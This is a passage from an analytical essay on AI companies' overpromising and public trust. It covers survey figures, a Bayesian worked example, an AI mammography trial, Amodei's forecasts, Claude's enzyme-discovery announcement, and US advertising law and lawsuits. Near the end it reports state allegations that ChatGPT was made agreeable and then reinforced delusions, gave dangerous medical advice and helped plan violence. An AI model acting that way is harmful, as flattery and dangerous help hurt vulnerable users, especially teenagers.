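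A larger survey produced a much lower number. Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in late 2025, and only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. YouGov drew its respondents from an online panel, so Roser's warning applies despite the large sample. But Anthropic had no reason to exaggerate a result that embarrasses it.

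The question behind the 15% figure was about handing over decisions, so the other 85% don't necessarily think AI companies are dishonest. Someone might think a company is competent and truthful and still want somebody else to decide. Gallup's figure of 27% who trust businesses to use AI responsibly covers a broader group, because "businesses" includes a bank that buys a chatbot as well as the company that built it.

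Trust in a company is separate from trust in its leaders, since a person can have firm views about Anthropic without having heard of Dario Amodei. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported that surveys in Europe and America show distrust extending to the executives who promote AI. But a poll about companies doesn't measure trust in their executives, so neither Pew's 59% nor Anthropic's 15% shows whether a particular chief executive is the wrong person to argue for AI.

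### What people inside the companies expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its employees and the public mostly the same questions about the future of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), describes the method. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in panel, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", and the researchers left them out of the percentages. Counting them would have lowered the public's figure from 39% to between 31% and 34%. That figure rose to 44% when the survey was repeated in September, so it isn't very stable, but neither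 change comes close to closing the gap between the public and employees.

Employees may know more, since they see unreleased models. They have also chosen to work at a company that expects AI to transform the world, and they gain if it succeeds. The survey doesn't show which of these explains their confidence.

One clue is that 59% of Anthropic's staff say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. An employee who predicts big savings for everyone may really be saving that much time. But many of Anthropic's staff work with software, where AI is especially useful, and a nurse or an electrician may never see such savings. Axios observed in September that most people find AI only modestly useful, "a more clever Google search". A company that assumes everyone will benefit as much as its own staff will therefore overpromise, even if nobody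 there is lying.

The two groups also interpret the same prediction differently. Over half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. A company that tells workers AI will soon do most of their work may mean it as good news, but the survey suggests that many will take it as a forecast of layoffs.

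The gap extends beyond Anthropic. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based on a 2024 survey of 5,410 adults and a separate survey of AI experts, found that the two groups differed widely in their enthusiasm and predictions.

A company can therefore lose trust by saying what it sincerely believes. If a prediction that nearly all its employees consider sober sounds like a sales pitch to most listeners, the company loses trust immediately, long before anyone can check the prediction. The company doesn't have to understate its beliefs, but it should say that the prediction is its own expectation, that most people don't share it, and what evidence it has that they haven't seen.

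### How a missed promise lowers trust

A missed promise can do damage even if nobody thinks less of the company's character. People judge what they get against what they expected. A model that makes drug discovery 20% faster would be a fine achievement, but it would disappoint anyone who had been promised a tenfold speedup.

Listeners may also ask why the company didn't deliver what it promised. If they blame incompetence, they may doubt the company only on that subject. Someone who thinks an AI company is bad at biology can still believe its account of a security test. But if they blame dishonesty, they have reason to doubt that account too. Being thought dishonest is therefore much worse than being thought incompetent in one subject for a company that asks the public to believe what it says about dangers.

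Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should change a belief, shows how much a miss might matter. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a listener is 60% confident that a firm is reliable, and thinks that reliable firms keep 80% of their promises while unreliable ones keep 30%. Imagine 100 such firms, each making one promise:

- Of the 60 reliable firms, 12 miss (20%).
- Of the 40 unreliable firms, 28 miss (70%).
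- So 40 firms miss, and 12 of those 40 are reliable, which is 30%.

One miss therefore cuts the listener's confidence from 60% to 30%. A second miss of the same kind would cut it to about 11%.

Now suppose everyone knew that the promise was unlikely to be kept, with reliable firms succeeding 30% of the time and unreliable ones 10%. Of the 60 reliable firms, 42 miss, and of the 40 unreliable firms, 36 miss. After a miss, the listener's confidence that the firm is reliable falls only from 60% to 42 out of 78, or about 54%, because both kinds of firm were likely to fail.

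If a firm succeeds, having admitted the odds makes surprisingly little difference to how much the listener trusts it. The listener's trust rises to 80% when the firm keeps an ordinary promise and to about 82% when it keeps one it called a long shot.

In this example, a firm overpromises when it presents the long shot as an ordinary promise. A reliable firm that does so will still miss 70% of the time, but listeners will judge each miss by the stricter standard for ordinary promises, and their confidence in the firm will drop to 30%. Averaged over hits and misses, their confidence ends at 45%, compared with about 62% if the firm had been open about the odds.

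The example makes candor look a little too easy. An unreliable firm also loses less trust if it calls everything a long shot, so listeners can't treat the label as proof of honesty. The warning has to come before the failure, because a company that says afterwards that success was always unlikely is admitting that it knew and didn't say so.

Distrust can also spread to firms that promised nothing. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that two AI companies are either both reliable or both unreliable, and a 50% chance that their reliability is unrelated. If the first company misses an ordinary promise and the listener's confidence that it is reliable falls to 30%, confidence in the second falls from 60% to 45%, halfway between 30% and 60%.

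People seem to judge AI systems as a group. *Algorithmic Transference* (Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments about AI in government. Participants who learned that one AI system had failed tended to expect another to fail too. This effect was weaker when participants learned of one person's failure and were judging another person. The experiments suggest this is because people think AI systems are more alike than people are. The experiments studied system failures, so they don't prove that one company's broken promise harms its rivals, but they make that more plausible.

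### Hype and trust in science

Scholars had argued for years that hype damages public trust in science before people made the same argument about AI companies. Many claimed that the public must lose trust in biotechnology once exaggerated promises about it failed. Zubin Master and David Resnik (2013) pointed out in *Hype and Public Trust in Science* that little was known about whether this was true. They called for empirical studies and explained why a causal link would be difficult to establish.

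The effect of hype on public trust is hard to measure, partly because researchers first have to decide what counts as hype. In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, Kristen Intemann (2022) argued that hype is exaggeration of the positive aspects of science that undermines the goals of science communication in a particular context. On this account, researchers can't identify hype just by counting superlatives in press releases. They have to judge each claim in context, because a hopeful sentence that does no harm in a grant application might mislead a patient who is choosing a treatment. Intemann's paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't measure trust.

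Later experiments tested part of the mechanism. When researchers repeat published psychology experiments, they often fail to get the original result. Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Birte Englich (2020), in *No Replication, No Trust?*, found that people who learned how often this happens trusted psychology less. Yotam Ophir and Kathleen Hall Jamieson (2021) found that reading news stories about problems in science lowered people's trust in scientists, especially when the stories presented science as in crisis.

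These experiments randomly assigned what participants read, so they provide causal evidence that news of failure lowers trust, at least shortly after people read it. But they didn't vary how much anyone had promised beforehand, so they can't show whether overpromising makes the loss worse. An experiment on AI could test this by giving some participants a confident forecast and others a cautious one, then telling half of each group that the forecast had failed. If news of the failure lowered trust more among those who had read the confident forecast, the difference would be the effect of the promise.

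Science is also a counterexample to the simplest version of the theory, that overpromising lowers public trust. In *Below the Surface*, Sobkowicz (2026) says that researchers overpromise to win grants, and that close to 100% of funded projects then report success. Sobkowicz asked funding agencies how many projects had failed to reach the breakthroughs they promised. The agencies answered "none", or said they didn't provide such information. Yet people in wealthy democracies express quite high trust in research as a whole, though some refuse particular things scientists recommend.

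If Sobkowicz is right, overpromising has little effect on trust as long as the public doesn't notice the broken promises. He worries that hidden damage may be accumulating and could end in a sudden collapse, but he raises this as a question for research, not a finding. AI companies' broken promises are easier to notice than those in a grant application, which few voters remember, because millions of people hear a chief executive say in public that AI will cure diseases and can see whether it does.

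### Is overpromising the cause?

Broken promises about AI don't easily explain the rise in public concern. Concern jumped by August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, which was far too early for companies to have failed to deliver on a promise to cure cancer. Promises about earlier technology might have primed people to be suspicious, but that is a different claim from saying that AI companies lost trust by breaking their own.

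Baker's explanation fits 2023 better. That May, Amodei, Sam Altman and other AI leaders signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But 2023 was also the year when many people first tried a chatbot, read about students cheating with one or worried about their jobs, and Pew's figures can't separate these influences. The later figures give less support to Baker's complaint about Amodei himself. Pew's total rose only from 50% in June 2025 to 52% a year later, although Amodei published his long essay on the risks in between, in January 2026. Gallup's figure also rose over about the same period, but many other things could have caused that.

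Fear of job loss is the strongest rival explanation. In Anthropic's survey of the public, it was the most common fear in every state, shared by 64% of respondents. People worried about crime, surveillance and terrorism more often than about AI "going rogue", which suggests that warnings of catastrophe are not their main concern. According to McClain and Park, 71% of adults now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among people under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73% over the same two years, while their general concern about AI rose by 16 points.

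Among older adults, expecting job losses doesn't go with greater concern. People over 65 are the least likely to expect job losses (63%) but the most likely to be more concerned than excited (59%). People aged 50 to 64 expect job losses almost as often as young people do, yet they are the least concerned group. Fear of job losses may explain much of the recent alarm among young people, but it can't be the only cause of concern. This rival explanation also isn't entirely separate from what companies say, since executives have been among the most vocal in predicting job losses.

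Energy prices do not explain the national figures well. Higher bills give people near data centers a reason to oppose the centers, but organized opposition was still growing fast in early 2026, when Pew's total had been flat for more than two years. A better test would compare people whose bills rose because of a data center with similar people whose bills did not.

Social media's record is harder to assess. The Anthropic survey noted that the most common fears about AI were already familiar from other technologies, such as misinformation from social media and dependency from smartphones. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 69% of respondents thought AI would weaken bonds between people. It also found that 64% thought AI would undermine people's sense of purpose, though the question about purpose offered only one alternative, that AI would help them find greater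 purpose. The report describes its sample in some places as American adults and in others as adults who use chatbots, so it is unclear whom these figures represent. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in 2025 that her surveys suggested similar fears, that AI will degrade basic human abilities and that nobody can control it.

These fears sound like complaints about social media, and people who feel that one technology made them lonelier have a reason to be wary of the next, though the resemblance alone doesn't show that one fear caused the other. A pollster could ask people how social media had affected them and see whether those who felt harmed trusted AI companies less than otherwise similar people did.

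Amodei's explanation, a general distrust of institutions, accounts for the level of distrust better than for its rise. Only 15% of respondents in the Anthropic survey trusted AI companies, but the federal government, state and local governments and international bodies each scored only 19% or 20%. In Pew's survey, 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% lacked confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Most distrust of AI companies may therefore be distrust of anyone powerful. But people do make distinctions, since more than twice as many trusted independent experts as trusted any government. And a suspicion that is decades old can't explain why concern jumped by 14 points in eight months.

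The evidence that overpromising caused today's distrust is weak. Experiments make the link plausible, but the polls don't isolate it, and other explanations fit the timing of the distrust better. Overpromising may do more damage in the future. When Anthropic asked people to pick their three main hopes for AI from a list of 17, 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, the most common choice. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found large hopes alongside growing worry. Amodei may be right that people hear "AI will cure cancer" as a cliché, but it is also what they most want from AI, so they will probably remember the date if a company gives them one.

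## Stating a benefit so that it can be checked

A company that says when AI will cure a disease, or how much good its product has already done, gives people something to hold it to. Many statements about the benefits of AI give them nothing. Nobody could say what evidence would prove or disprove "AI is transforming medicine". To turn a sentence like that into one that an outsider can check, its writer can work through five steps:

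1. Decide whether the statement is a benefit claim, a forecast or a promise. A benefit claim needs evidence of what happened, a forecast needs reasons, and a promise needs the means to keep it.
2. Name the people it covers, the comparison and the size of the difference.
3. Give the date and any conditions.
4. Say what result would show that the statement is false.
5. Say who measured the result and who paid for the work.

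It is easy to state a benefit without saying what the technology is being compared with. A chatbot that answers 90% of medical questions correctly helps patients only if what they would otherwise use does worse. Companies also have a reason not to say what result would prove a claim wrong, since they would have to withdraw the claim if that result occurred. But if nobody at the company can think of such a result, the sentence isn't a factual claim and the company shouldn't present it as one.

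### A benefit claim: AI in breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of a Swedish trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). In the AI group, software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them spot cancers.

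Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. The rest were *interval cancers*, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. So out of 1,000 women with breast cancer, screening with AI would find the cancer in 805 and standard screening in 738, a difference of 67.

Most women who go for screening don't have cancer, though, and they will want to know the difference per 1,000 women screened. The trial's rates of interval cancer make it possible to work this out. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and these were the 19.5% of cancers that screening missed. The total was therefore 1.55 ÷ 0.195, or 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, and screening found 6.40 of them. The same calculation for the standard group gives the second column:

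| Per 1,000 women screened | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.40 | 4.96 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| All cancers | 7.95 | 6.72 |

Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women screened, or one more for every 700 women. The same result can be correctly stated as 67 more cancers per 1,000 women with cancer, but a company that left out "with cancer" would make the effect look almost fifty times too large.

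The bottom row of the table shows that screening with AI found 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women, although random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group. Chance could account for some of this gap. AI may also have caught some cancers early that standard screening would find in a later round. Others might never have caused any trouble. Doctors call the detection of such cancers overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that the women didn't need. The detection figures don't show how much each explanation contributes to the gap.

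A clear fall in interval cancers would be better evidence that AI was catching dangerous cancers in time. The rate was 12% lower with AI, or about two fewer cancers per 10,000 women screened, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. There were fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89), which is encouraging, but that comparison was only descriptive.

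The researchers had set out to test whether AI made screening worse. They decided beforehand that AI would pass if the data ruled out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more, and it passed narrowly, since the top of the range was 18%. This is a good model for the fourth step because anyone who read the plan could see, before the result was in, what would count against AI.

False alarms didn't increase either. In both groups, about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer got one.

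An honest headline would be "AI helped find about 1.4 more breast cancers per 1,000 women screened in Swedish trial, with no more false alarms", and the first sentence under it should say that the trial hasn't shown whether fewer women die. "AI cuts missed breast cancers by 12%" would be misleading, because chance could easily explain the 12% difference in the data.

Published headlines also misstated or obscured this result. Allegretto's headline, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, got it backwards, since there were fewer interval cancers with AI and screening by definition doesn't find them. The article then opened with the 12% reduction as a finding. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) was accurate, but few people outside medicine know what "noninferior" means. Most readers would understand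 "no worse than two radiologists", though that would be slightly too strong because the trial allowed for a small worsening.

The date of a claim matters too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, separates three planned analyses of the trial, which covered different groups of women and different outcomes. The earliest included the first 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. A company that announced "20% more cancers found" then would have claimed more than the data supported, even though the later figures were better.

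A cancer charity, Sweden's regional cancer centers and the government funded the trial, so readers have less reason to suspect a sales pitch than if the software's maker had paid. The maker could fairly cite the result for the version the radiologists used. A company that sells chatbots could not cite it as evidence about its own models, because the trial tested a program specialized for reading mammograms. Even the maker would need to be careful in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so the trial's comparison with two doesn't apply.

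### A forecast: the end of most disease

"AI will cure cancer" seems to be a shortened version of a forecast in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. His central prediction was that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He thought this might bring the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, the elimination of most cancer, cures for most genetic diseases, the prevention of Alzheimer's and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He also thought most mental illness could probably be cured.

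Amodei attached several conditions to this:

- "Powerful AI" has to exist first. He defined it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to direct laboratory equipment, and running as millions of copies.
- The 5 to 10 years start only when it exists. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.
- Things have to go right, which includes avoiding the disasters he usually writes about.
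- New treatments still have to go through experiments and clinical trials. He thought a drug that worked very well could get through in about a year.
- The forecast covers most cancer and allows for some rare, difficult kinds to remain. He wrote that reductions of 95% or more in both cases and deaths "seem possible".

"AI will cure cancer" leaves out all of these. Someone with a tumor could hear it as a statement about their own treatment. On Amodei's terms, if powerful AI had arrived at the end of 2026, the results would be due between 2031 and 2036. In his January 2026 essay, he expected AI as capable as all humans within two years. If that is the same thing as powerful AI, the range would be 2033 to 2038 at the latest.

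The full version isn't easy to check either, because nobody is responsible for deciding when the 5 to 10 years begin. A model could prove unsolved theorems, which is part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI, years before it could run a laboratory better than any human. Until everyone agrees that powerful AI has arrived, a defender of the forecast can say that the period hasn't started.

Amodei's claim that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95% can be checked against the trend he cited. He argued that medicine was already making large gains without AI, and that cancer death rates had fallen about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, they would be 64% lower after 50 years (1 − 0.98^50) and 87% lower after 100 years, and a 95% reduction would take about 148 years. So if AI only compressed a century of progress at the old pace into a decade, the reduction would fall short of 95%. AI might do more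 than that, but readers should know that his figure depends on this extra assumption.

The same trend gives a baseline. Ten more years of ordinary progress would cut the death rate by about 18% with no help from AI, so a company shouldn't take credit for that much. A forecaster who wanted to be held to account could write something like this:

> If AI that outperforms the best scientists in most fields exists by the end of 2028, as judged by a panel we name now, I expect the age-adjusted death rate from cancer in the United States to be at least 64% lower in 2038 than in 2028. If the rate has fallen by less than a third, I will have been badly wrong about cancer.

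The 64% comes from the cautious end of Amodei's range, 50 years of progress in 10. A forecaster could choose a cutoff other than a third, but it has to be written down before the result is known. The cutoff also makes the forecast much simpler to score.

Amodei warned readers that his list rested on no rigorous method and would "almost certainly prove wrong in the details". The warning is candid, but so broad that it would excuse almost any failed prediction. He left his predictions vivid because he thought a concrete vision would advance the discussion more than a heavily hedged one. He may be right, and a date and a number would make the vision more concrete.

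### An announcement: Claude's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* introduced the company's new biology laboratory and its first finding. CRISPR is a bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. The new system comes from viruses that infect bacteria, and Anthropic said that Claude had found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

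In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) describes how scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21.5 hours without human input, planning tasks, reviewing each other's work and filing 19 reports for people to read. While reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme, one agent noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them. Anthropic's scientists later found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs.

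Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery wasn't new to him. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reported that he had studied the system for four years, that his team had often used Claude in the work, and that he suspected Anthropic's discovery had drawn on that work. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported in October that he considered the discovery "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished one. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

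Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them, according to a New York Times report that also ran in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). A coincidence is plausible, since two groups searching public DNA data for unusual enzymes may well find the same one, and scientists have often made the same discovery independently. But an outsider can't confirm Anthropic's answer without seeing what went into Claude's training.

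The paper behind the announcement, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, offers some evidence for Anthropic's side. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that transcripts of the agents' work show Claude noticing the repeats in the DNA itself, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it more likely that Claude really saw the pattern, but it is weaker evidence about why an agent was looking at that stretch of DNA. All six authors work at Anthropic.

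Most of the dispute comes down to what Anthropic needed to state about three things.

Calling a system "novel" invites readers to assume that nobody else knew about it. A scientist can check whether a system appears in published papers and public databases, but not whether another laboratory has it in a notebook. "We found no published description of this system as of September 2026" would have been easier to check, because anyone could disprove it with one earlier paper. It would also have stayed true after Mestre came forward, because his team's work was unpublished.

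*Function.* Anthropic did well to state in the summary of its post that the function was still unknown. Constantin adds that the team hadn't yet shown that the enzyme was active. But the post opened with famous discoveries, including CRISPR and the enzyme that made modern DNA copying possible, which encourages readers to expect another. Anthropic should have said how rarely an odd stretch of DNA turns into a useful tool. Even CRISPR was known to biologists for about 25 years before anyone realized it could edit genes at will, as Amodei notes in his own essay.

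The 21.5 hours without human input covered only the search. People chose the type of enzyme and the database, built the software in which the agents worked and read the 19 reports. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that human scientists perform all of the laboratory work. The phrase "high-level direction" is too vague to settle Mestre's doubt, but the exact instructions and complete logs would settle much of it by showing whether anyone had told the agents to look for repeats.

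A version that covered all three might read: "Claude agents searched a public database for 21.5 hours without human input and flagged an enzyme system we couldn't find in the literature. Our scientists chose what to search for, selected this result from 19 reports and did the laboratory tests. We don't know what the system does or whether the enzyme works." That is still an impressive result, but it is only a discovery. Anthropic would have to forecast any benefit to patients separately.

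### From the study to the headline

The description of the enzyme system changed between the scientific paper, Anthropic's post and Constantin's headline. A reader could end up expecting a new way to edit genes even if nobody had lied. The paper's title mentions "tandem repeat arrays", and its abstract doesn't mention CRISPR. Anthropic's post called them "CRISPR-like repeats". Constantin's headline called the whole enzyme system CRISPR-like, though it also said the system's function was unknown. The system resembles CRISPR in how its DNA is laid out, but it lacks the *cas* genes that sit near CRISPR's repeats.

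Researchers have measured this kind of drift in health news. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They counted three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers that went further than the paper's, stronger claims about cause and effect, and conclusions about people that the paper had drawn only about animals or cells. Much of it was already in the press releases, and the news usually followed them:

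| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News with it, if the press release had it | News with it, if the press release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

This was an observational study, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some topics may tempt everyone to exaggerate. But copying is a plausible explanation. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* describes journalists who have to produce more stories in less time and who routinely reuse press releases without enough checking. A university or an AI company therefore can't easily blame reporters for an exaggeration in its own press release.

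A press release may not need exaggeration to get noticed. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019), which repeated a 2014 study with press releases from 2014 and 2015, notes that exaggeration had not appeared to attract more coverage in the earlier research. Press officers may also have responded to the criticism. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports fewer exaggerated claims about cause and effect after the 2014 study came out, though something else could have caused the improvement.

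*Claims of causality in health news* (2019) reports an experiment that tests the press officer's worry more directly. Rachel Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 312 press releases from nine press offices to different kinds of editing. In some, they matched the headline and main claim to the strength of the evidence, so that a correlation wasn't described as cause and effect. In others, they added an explicit warning about cause and effect. The rest got both changes or neither.

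The editing made only a small difference to news headlines. Headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the press release had been assigned to have its claims corrected, and 52% of the time when it hadn't. The difference was small partly because press officers had started writing the unedited releases more carefully too. When the researchers grouped the releases by whether their claims were accurate, 60% of headlines matched the evidence after an accurate release and 32% after an inaccurate one. This second comparison isn't randomized, so it may exaggerate the effect.

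Caution didn't noticeably reduce the press offices' coverage. About 55% of press releases made the news, whether or not they were assigned to have their claims corrected. The trial covered health research from universities, journals and funders, so its results might not apply to AI companies. But a company as well known as Anthropic has even less need to exaggerate to get into the news, since reporters would probably have covered its first biology result under a plainer title.

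## Where exaggeration becomes unlawful

Exaggerating a discovery in a press release is usually legal if the release isn't used to sell anything. That changes when a company uses the same exaggeration to sell a subscription, a phone or shares. In the United States, consumer law covers what a company tells its customers, and securities law covers what it tells investors.

### Puffery and factual claims

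The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The advertiser doesn't have to intend to mislead them. *Puffery* is vague praise that the law does not treat as a factual claim, because ordinary buyers don't take it as one.

The same words can be puffery in one advertisement and a factual claim in another. In 2000 a federal appeals court thought the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself, since nobody can measure "better". But Papa John's had also used the slogan with advertisements comparing its sauce and dough to Pizza Hut's, and the court thought this made it a misleading claim of fact. Pizza Hut still lost, because it hadn't shown that the slogan affected what anyone bought.

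Before making a factual claim, an advertiser must have evidence for it, which lawyers call *substantiation*. A company without this evidence breaks the rule even if its claim later turns out to be true. How much evidence it needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing and what experts would consider reasonable. A company that cites tests in an advertisement must have those tests, and health claims generally need sound scientific studies.

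Here is how five slogans would probably fare:

| Slogan | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI that just gets you" | Puffery | No test could show that it is false. |
| "The world's first robot lawyer" | Factual claim | Customers could take it to mean that the service does a lawyer's work. |
| "98% accurate at spotting AI-written text" | Factual claim | Anyone with a set of sample texts can check it. |
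| "Safe for teenagers" | Probably a factual claim | Parents would rely on it, and the company's records of dangerous conversations could contradict it. |
| "AI will cure cancer" | Usually a forecast or opinion | It describes no product. On a page selling a health app to patients, it could imply that the app helps treat cancer. |

Two of these are based on real advertisements, by the companies DoNotPay and Workado, and the FTC acted against both.

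### The FTC's cases

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Lina Khan, then its chair, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) judged that four of the five were deceptive marketing cases that would have been unremarkable without the connection to AI.

According to Perkins Coie's *With Operation AI Comply, the FTC Steps Up AI Enforcement*, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" did not live up to its promise to substitute for human legal expertise. State AG Report's *FTC Targets Companies Allegedly Using AI to Deceive Consumers* adds that DoNotPay had allegedly failed to test the quality and accuracy of its legal help. The second allegation is about substantiation, since without testing the company would have had no good grounds for saying its help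 was excellent, even if it was. Claims Journal's *FTC Announces Crackdown on Deceptive AI Claims, Schemes* (2024) reported that DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to tell people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits.

Three other cases concerned businesses that said AI would help customers earn money from online shops. An August 2025 update to *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (Werner, 2024) reports that the operators of Ascend Ecom and Ecommerce Empire Builders accepted permanent bans on marketing business opportunities. The third business, FBA Machine, shut down permanently.

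In the fifth case, the FTC accused Rytr of giving its users the means to deceive others, rather than of exaggerating. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce fake product reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set aside its order. It concluded that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened innovation.

The FTC kept pursuing exaggerated claims under the new leadership. In April 2025 it alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general writing, little better than chance. Workado had built the detector for academic writing. The company settled without a fine. Another company, accessiBe, paid $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility guidelines.

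These sums are small partly because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement. It first obtains an order, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation.

### Apple's advertised Siri

Apple's case concerned a feature that did not exist yet. In June 2024 Apple demonstrated a version of its assistant, Siri, that would use a person's messages and calendar to answer questions. It then advertised this version while selling the iPhone 16. In March 2025 Apple said the feature would take longer than expected and withdrew a television advertisement that showed the feature.

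Customers sued Apple that month in a federal court in California, arguing that they had bought phones, or paid more for them, because of a feature the phones didn't have. Shareholders filed a separate suit in June 2025. By then, the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own review body, had recommended that Apple change or drop its "available now" claims. It found that Apple's website gave the impression that the new Siri came with the phone. Apple disagreed with parts of the decision but said it would comply.

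Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said in June 2025 that the demonstration had used real, working software, which turned out not to be reliable enough to release. That would help Apple answer a charge that it invented the feature, and a defender could argue that the company made an honest forecast that proved wrong. This defense is weaker against a customer who read "available now", since those words describe the present.

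In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would help power a more personalized Siri due that year. Late delivery might reduce customers' losses, but it can't make a 2024 advertisement for it accurate. An AI company takes a similar risk if it sells annual subscriptions by describing next year's model.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, Arkansas, Montana, Idaho, West Virginia and Arizona sued OpenAI in separate state courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said OpenAI "claims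 ChatGPT is safe" while it does these things.

AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reported that the suits rely on consumer protection laws. What OpenAI told people therefore matters as well as what ChatGPT did. To prove deception, the states will need to identify what OpenAI said or left out and show that it would mislead an ordinary user or parent, because a terrible conversation is not proof by itself. OpenAI can argue that general statements about caring for safety are aspirations, but that argument would be much weaker if the company had made a specific assurance that its own records contradicted.

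OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. "Industry-leading" is close to puffery, but anyone can check whether competitors lack parental controls. OpenAI's description of its precautions doesn't settle whether its earlier statements about safety were accurate.

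The courts have not decided whether the allegations are true. Florida had already sued in June, and California was suing by mid-November. The possible cost is large. The suits followed Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

### European and British rules

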